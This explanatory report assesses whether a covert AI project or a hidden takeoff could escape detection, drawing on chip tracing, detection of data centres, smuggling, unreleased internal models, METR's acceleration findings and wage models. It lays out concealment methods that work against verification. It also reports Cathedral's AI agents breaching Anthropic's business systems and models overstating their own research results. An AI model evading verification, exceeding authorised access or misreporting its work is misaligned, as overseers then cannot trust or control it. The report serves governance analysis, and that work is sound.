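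Chips leave a trail of sales records. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of AI treaty enforcement by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That remainder, 5% of the world's stock, is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

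It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or what it is being used for. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites. A company could also run a secret project inside a publicly known data centre, because satellites would show only the building and its cooling equipment.

The staff are few enough for a foreign intelligence agency to watch. Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. An agency could notice which of them changed jobs, stopped publishing or moved to a remote town, and it could try to recruit one. Scher suggests rewarding people who reveal secret projects, on the model of the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has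 paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and with time. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it each year. If 1,000 people know, the secret has a 61% chance of lasting six months but only a 5% chance of lasting three years. If AI does most of the work and only 100 people know, the chance of lasting three years rises to 74%.

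### How small a site escapes notice

Researchers measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, if nobody was deliberately hiding them. Outsiders could recognise these sites by their cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

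Detection quickly gets harder below that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records help identify large sites because data centres draw steady power day and night, though so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a manageable number to check, but millions of commercial customers use about as much electricity as 100 chips.

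The 10,000 figure is based on one piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites because they have better satellites and other sources.

What a project could do with a site of a given size depends on how much computing a powerful model requires. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

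The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The assumptions are that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the project achieves 40% of this in practice.

| H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years |
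| 1,000 | A building with a supermarket's chillers | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | A small building with a very large cooling plant | 9.5 months | 4 weeks |
| 100,000 | A site using as much power as 100,000 households | 4 weeks | 3 days |

So a hidden site near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect could train a model of the size Kaplan described in less than a year. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that regulators who look only at training runs above 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

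In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals to enforce an AI treaty by counting chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more computation. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that improvements made in 2026 would cut the requirement to about 10^26. If the requirement kept falling threefold every year, it would reach 10^25 about two years later, and a site with 1,000 chips could then train such a model in less than ten months.

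But the final training run is a small part of what a leading project does. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The company also needs chips for experiments, for serving customers and for the AI that its own researchers use. In a takeoff, the project would need many more chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. Kaplan's figure is therefore better evidence that a state could secretly reproduce an existing model than that it could secretly overtake everyone else. A project with a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have 0.5% of the world's stock, and it would need far better methods than its competitors to stay ahead.

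Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has tried to estimate how dangerous such a cluster would be under a treaty between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of its proposal, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of all chips, and that a cheater who hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The group made this estimate before Kaplan's disclosure, and another LessWrong user argued that covert projects now looked easier than it had assumed. But even if the estimate is several times too high, it still counts against a moderate takeoff at a hidden site, because such a takeoff would take far less than a decade.

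### Deliberate hiding

A state that tried hard to hide a project could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide.

The project could avoid the public grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce about 130 MW, enough to run 100,000 H100s. Chips are also becoming more efficient. That study estimates that computing per watt improves 1.6 times a year, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 1.34 times for whole machines. At those rates, the power needed for the same computing would fall from 130 MW to 10 MW in about five and a half to nine years.

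The project might also put its chips underwater or divide the training among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the usual detection methods are weak against both, and suggests using suppliers' records and checking known data centres for hidden rooms. It is unclear whether anybody could build an underwater data centre large enough to train a frontier model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect one.

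In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that rivals can probably see one another's AI projects today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change.

### China's smuggled chips and secret machine

Evidence from China suggests that a state can hide chips more easily than it can hide a data centre full of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

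Chip smuggling methods can be simple. A 2025 report by CNAS, an American think tank, describes dealers who used foreign shell companies and labelled their shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 42 such orders and cost about $5 billion, which a government could afford.

Smuggling alone does not create a secret project, because the chips go to many different buyers. If the Chinese government gathered 660,000 H100s in one place, the chips would need about 860 MW of power, nearly three times as much as Colossus. The government could keep them scattered, but the connections between sites would slow some kinds of training.

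Large building plans also generate paperwork, even in a country with a controlled press. Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in western China with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips by reading investment documents, tenders and company filings, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. About 70% of the chips were to go to a single state-owned site in Xinjiang. Yet none of the American sources Bloomberg asked had heard of the plans, Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* reports, so the people who need such information may not notice it even when it is public. The companies were not trying very hard to hide their plans, which makes the case weak evidence about what a military project could conceal.

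Suspicions of secret AI projects are much easier to find than evidence of them. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, speculates that a huge military building site near Beijing might hide a campus for AGI research. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a covert programme would try to conceal any. The same reasoning applies to every building site in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one in particular.

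The best recent example of a hidden programme is a Chinese project to build chipmaking machines rather than AI. In December 2025, Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Until then, only ASML had built one. The team included former ASML engineers, at least one of whom received an identity card with a false name. They finished the prototype, which nearly filled a factory floor, in early 2025. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

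The Shenzhen team kept its work from the public for years, so a modern state can still run a secret technical programme with highly skilled recruits. But the programme fitted on one factory floor and needed much less equipment than a frontier AI developer does. It was also trying to catch up with a Dutch company rather than lead the world. People who knew about the programme talked to reporters before it had achieved its aim.

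### Models that outsiders cannot use

Developers can hide what their best systems can do much more easily than they can hide their own existence. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that a company could use its strongest model to automate its own research without releasing the model. Progress might then speed up enormously while the products on sale changed little. The company could gain great economic power, or lose control of its AI, before outsiders knew there was reason to worry. The paper recommended that companies tell selected government bodies about the systems they use internally.

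When that paper appeared, outsiders had little evidence beyond rumours and the known delay between training a model and selling it. They now have direct evidence from the charts that Anthropic published with Kaplan's article. The charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company was selling. The August model had existed for more than three months.

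OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart on 22 November that included an unreleased model from the same month. The chart showed only pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is a useful clue to a model's strength, but it doesn't reflect the later stage, when reinforcement learning trains the model to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability.

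An internal model's results can reveal more about its abilities than a chart can. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI did not need to hire hundreds of mathematicians or build anything outsiders could have noticed.

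A company can also share a model with a few outsiders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before others had a comparable model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic withheld details of the advance behind the model because it considered them too sensitive for its research, though it told outside reviewers more. The public knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but most people could not use it and rivals did not know how to copy it.

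Outsiders learned about all these models because the developers chose to tell them. Companies have good reasons to do so, since they need customers and investors and their researchers want credit. These reasons would weaken if a government paid for the work, or if a model became more valuable for research inside the company than as a product.

Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes to report how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Such figures would make a takeoff harder to hide, but the company could stop publishing them, and it would have the most reason to stop when progress became explosive.

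A project that hides its abilities is not necessarily ahead, because its rivals may be hiding theirs too. In November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models, and neither could be sure how good the other's were. If every developer withholds its best system, a project that is far ahead may not know it. Its government might then hesitate to rely on the advantage, or might rush for fear that someone else was further ahead.

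### How methods get out

Developers say very little about how they train their models. For competitive reasons, they usually keep even the amount of computing they use secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's figure would have some downside for the company. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

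Rivals may still find the same methods for themselves. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No inspector could find every cluster that small, so a secret project could do much of its research undetected. But thousands of other groups can also afford eight chips, so a secret idea may not stay exclusive for long, as GCHQ found with public-key cryptography.

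Ideas that work only at large scale are easier to keep secret. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Finding out which methods work at large scale takes a lot of chips, so only a few developers have this knowledge. It would probably be a hidden project's most valuable secret.

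Hiring can transfer that knowledge quickly, because employees who leave will remember which experiments failed even if the company forbids them to take documents. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests how much competitors value experienced researchers. The Shenzhen team also relied on former ASML engineers for their knowledge.

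A case from October 2026 shows how spies might get into a leading developer. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A recording of executives might still reveal plans, the abilities of unreleased models or the results of important experiments.

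In the other case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the danger and broken Anthropic's rules for security testing, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

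Neither incident gave a rival a model or, as far as is publicly known, a training method. The companies appear to protect their weights better than their offices and business software. But people mostly hear about detected attempts, so the theft of a model would go unreported if nobody noticed it.

Researchers for an earlier study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The coverage does not say what the intruders took or how useful it was. The study examined how the United States could build superintelligence under state control, and its researchers interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and executives of AI companies.

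A model's weights are easy to carry, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Kokotajlo's group proposes searching everyone who enters or leaves a data centre and making its outgoing connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. These precautions would suit a military site better than a company that has to serve millions of customers from the same data centre.

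### Academics, armies and firms

Academics still look like the weakest candidates, mainly because they lack chips. A university team with 100 H100s would need 79 years to match the training Anthropic can do for one model. Scher expects academics and other researchers with few resources to make slow progress unless they discover an entirely new approach to AI. If they did, their work would be hard to detect.

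A military programme could provide guarded land and its own power supply, but it would have to get nearly everything else from the companies. It could most practically start by taking a company's trained model and running it on classified computers. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could use a copied model for weapons design or code-breaking, even if the site was too small to train a model that matched the leaders'. The programme would fall behind as soon as the company built a better model, unless the company kept handing over its new ones. To take the lead in AI itself, the programme would need the companies' researchers and a large share of their chips, and foreign governments would notice both disappearing from the market.

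A known company that hides its abilities fits the evidence best. It already has the chips and researchers, and ordinary commercial reasons for owning large data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had stronger models internally than the ones they were selling, in at least one case for more than three months. A company working with its government could probably keep foreign rivals unsure of its abilities throughout a six-month takeoff. To hide them for three years, it would have to stop its staff from talking or changing jobs, and keep selling weaker products than its competitors might offer.

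## Measurements of the pace of AI progress and the gap between competitors

How much a company gains by hiding its best model depends on how fast AI is improving and how far behind its rivals are. Researchers have measured the pace of progress fairly closely for software tasks, but they know much less about the gap between competitors.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, the non-profit with staff inside Anthropic. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon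 doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock, and averages their successful times. A model then tries the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its curve was very shallow. It would succeed 40% of the time on a task twice as long as its horizon, but its success rate reached 80% only on tasks as short as about 70 minutes.

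METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, and that AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. The people METR hires are new to each project, so they take longer than regular staff would. The tasks are tidy, with results that a program can check. The models did much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work.

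The exact figures are shaky. In March METR (2026) examined the errors in its older set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that the choice of tasks often made a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Without the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

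If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 9.5 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months.

Critics reply that the tasks are too unlike real work, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the same objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

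A constant ratio of 33 would matter less than it seems to, because it is about five doublings, so real work would follow the same curve 18 months later. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, METR's trend overstates both how capable AI is at real work and how fast it is improving.

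### Acceleration inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is already speeding up AI development, a question closer to the scenario. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

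The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much like marking an exam in which pupils answer different questions. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out.

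EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

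METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a pace of 2 would drop to about 1.2 without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some guessed that AI made them 12 times faster. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation.

There are other explanations. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined, and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without AI's help. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suggested that METR's chart also fits a single large jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

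Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A third possibility, more important for the scenario, is that Anthropic is actually speeding up faster than its competitors, in which case its lead is growing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models to the public data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

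Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the definition is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is automated research and not just more compute.

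In August Anthropic publicly reported that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report stated this less confidently. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

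In early November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

The statement is therefore partly a forecast. Anthropic's researchers can see results that nobody else can, so their forecast has some value, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued. But a company selling shares also benefits from appearing to lead an accelerating field. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

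### Tests of AI as a researcher

The evidence against a takeoff comes mainly from tests of research that requires judgement. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They had already been exposed to it, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

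Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they test open-ended research, while most benchmarks of AI research cover what *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls "narrow, verifiable tasks".

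METR's November update includes some harder-to-score tasks, and its results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks of this kind.

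These failures are compatible with a doubled pace. If AI did half of the research work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work, probably including much of the judgment about what to try and whether a result means anything. AI is weakest at this kind of judgment, and METR found that AI at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on its own.

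### How far behind the others are

The usual way to measure a lag is to take the follower's best score and look up when the leader first reached it. In January 2026 Epoch AI used its index to estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. A year earlier it had found lags of five to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

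These averages are not fully consistent. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so China's lag cannot be longer than theirs. The estimates cover different models and periods, and they predate the models of 2026. They support only a rough range of three to nine months for the lag.

The first developer's lead over the second is even harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, with a time horizon of 6.5 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic was about three months ahead. But the lead shrinks to two weeks if we use METR's figure for Opus 4.6 that excludes the public tasks and leave OpenAI's figure unchanged. A few dozen tasks can therefore determine whether the leader appears comfortably ahead of its rival or about level with it.

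A lag measured in months also depends on the current pace of progress. Dprkay noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public Anthropic models with the same dates. That gap equals three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year, but would have equaled nearly six weeks at the rate before October 2025. A fixed gap in ability equals less time when everybody speeds up, as in Kokotajlo's example of the hoarded ideas.

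Unreleased models bias all these estimates, because researchers normally compare release dates. The correction is simple if one knows how long each developer waited:

True lag = lag between releases + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

If an American company holds a model back for four months and a Chinese company for one, a public lag of seven months means a true lag of ten. If both wait equally long, the public lag equals the true lag. Between two American companies, different delays could reverse the order of who appears to be ahead, since a two-week lead is much shorter than the three months Anthropic held back one of its 2026 models.

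Secrecy can also lengthen the true lag, because a follower that trains its model on the answers of the leader's model has nothing to copy until the leader offers that model to customers. A follower that tunes its models to the benchmarks will look closer to the leader than it is.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If the leader is six months ahead and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's time horizon is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as the follower's. The table compares this ratio with the ratios for METR's first estimate of the doubling time and for twice the present pace.

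| Gap | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | about 100 times |

A state whose AI has 3.2 times the time horizon is not 3.2 times as powerful. On a task that the leader's model completes half the time, the follower's would succeed about a third of the time if both models' success rates fell as gradually with task length as those of Opus 4.6. When work is easy to check, the follower could partly make up the difference by retrying failed tasks. Retrying has limits, because a model may fail the same task every time. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

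The ratio also depends on the choice of scale. On Anthropic's index, six months of progress is a gain of about 15 points rather than a 3.2-fold increase. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where each step up is the same size. An improvement from one hour to 3.2 hours might matter more than one from 100 hours to 320, or much less.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how many copies of the model a country can run, or what factories and weapons it has. A follower with three times as many chips could put three times as many AI workers on a problem. The ratio of time horizons can also understate a lead. If only the leader's model can find a flaw that gives access to a rival's military network, a small difference in ability could decide a conflict.

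### Does this look like a takeoff?

The present pace is fast enough to be the beginning of a moderate takeoff. There is fairly good evidence that AI is contributing to it, at least at Anthropic. The evidence that the acceleration causes further acceleration is much weaker, and without that feedback a doubled pace might not increase any further.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and the research has to produce better AI.

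METR's findings strengthened his belief in the first link most. On the second, he argues that a doubled pace refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because a shortage of chips for experiments has not prevented it. A shortage could still matter later, especially if the best new methods work only in larger training runs. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But as Ord warned, early measurements reveal little about later progress. Suppose AI now improves at twice the old rate. The next six months will bring one year of progress at the old pace if the rate stays constant, and 1.2 years if it doubles every year. METR's confidence interval for the current rate runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old one, so measurements this imprecise could easily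 miss that difference. After three years the totals would be six years and about 20, a difference that would be obvious even with imprecise measurements.

Several measurements could give an earlier answer. METR could repeat its assessment every few months, ideally at more than one developer, to see whether the rate itself is rising. Faster progress without faster growth in compute would be especially informative. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. If the ratings for choosing research questions and interpreting results rose quickly, AI would be taking over the work that humans still do.

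The most convincing single result would be a model that passed Epoch AI's October test with a useful training method no human had thought of, and then helped build a successor that passed it faster. For one project to dominate, its lead, measured in months, would also have to hold steady or grow as the pace of progress increased. Public estimates are too imprecise to show this, and the developers who could supply better ones have commercial reasons to keep them private.

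## Jobs, wages and who receives the gains

Developers keep their best measurements of AI private, but anyone can look up employment and wage figures. These figures help show how much human work AI has taken over and who has gained from it. They show little about a secret system, because it affects jobs only when someone uses it.

### How AI could cap wages

If an AI accountant costs $20,000 a year to run, few employers will pay a human much more than that for the same work. When a firm chooses the AI, the money it used to spend on salaries goes to the owners of the model and the chips.

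The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do any job, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both workers and compute doubles output.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives food and energy production as examples. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, such as hospitality. AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold growth back. If all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, the result is a simple formula:

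Output = A × (Q + cH)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Hiring one more worker adds as much output as c more units of compute, so the wage is A × c. For example, suppose there are 100 workers, c is 1 and A is $50,000 a year:

| Units of compute | Total output | Each worker's wage | Workers' share of output |
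|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while the owners of compute receive all the growth. In the last row, the economy would lose only 1% of its output if everyone stopped working, which explains Restrepo's title. But if the 100 workers also owned equal shares of the compute, each would have an income of $5 million a year.

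Better algorithms can lower a worker's wage or leave it unchanged, depending on which jobs they apply to. If AI comes to need only a tenth of the compute to do one worker's job, and that worker can do nothing else, the wage falls from $50,000 to about $5,000. If AI needs only a tenth of the compute for every job, each unit of compute produces ten times as much and the wage stays at $50,000.

### Would workers be worse off?

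Restrepo argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before automation, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. They would have no reason to move there if they earned more outside it. The argument requires labour and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If the owners of AI outbid everyone else for land and energy, workers in the zone could not produce what people used to.

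In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Suppose a worker would earn $30,000 without machines, earns $80,000 today because the machines need a skilled operator, and would earn $50,000 after AGI. The worker would still earn more than without machines, consistent with Restrepo's result, but $30,000 a year less than today. They also worry that the owners of AI would gain enough political power to change how society distributes income.

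*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which wages can rise or fall. It ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over harder ones as technology advances. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, while capital accumulation makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages depend on which happens faster. In the model, wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even earlier if automation outpaces the growth of capital.

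A moderate takeoff could easily produce that last result. AI might learn to do most office work within a year, while new factories and power stations take several years to build.

New tasks can prevent mass unemployment only while people remain better or cheaper than AI at something, because the AI Restrepo describes could do the new tasks too. The usual reply to fears of mass unemployment is that technology creates tasks as well as destroying them. AI has already created some, such as checking its output and writing rules for its use.

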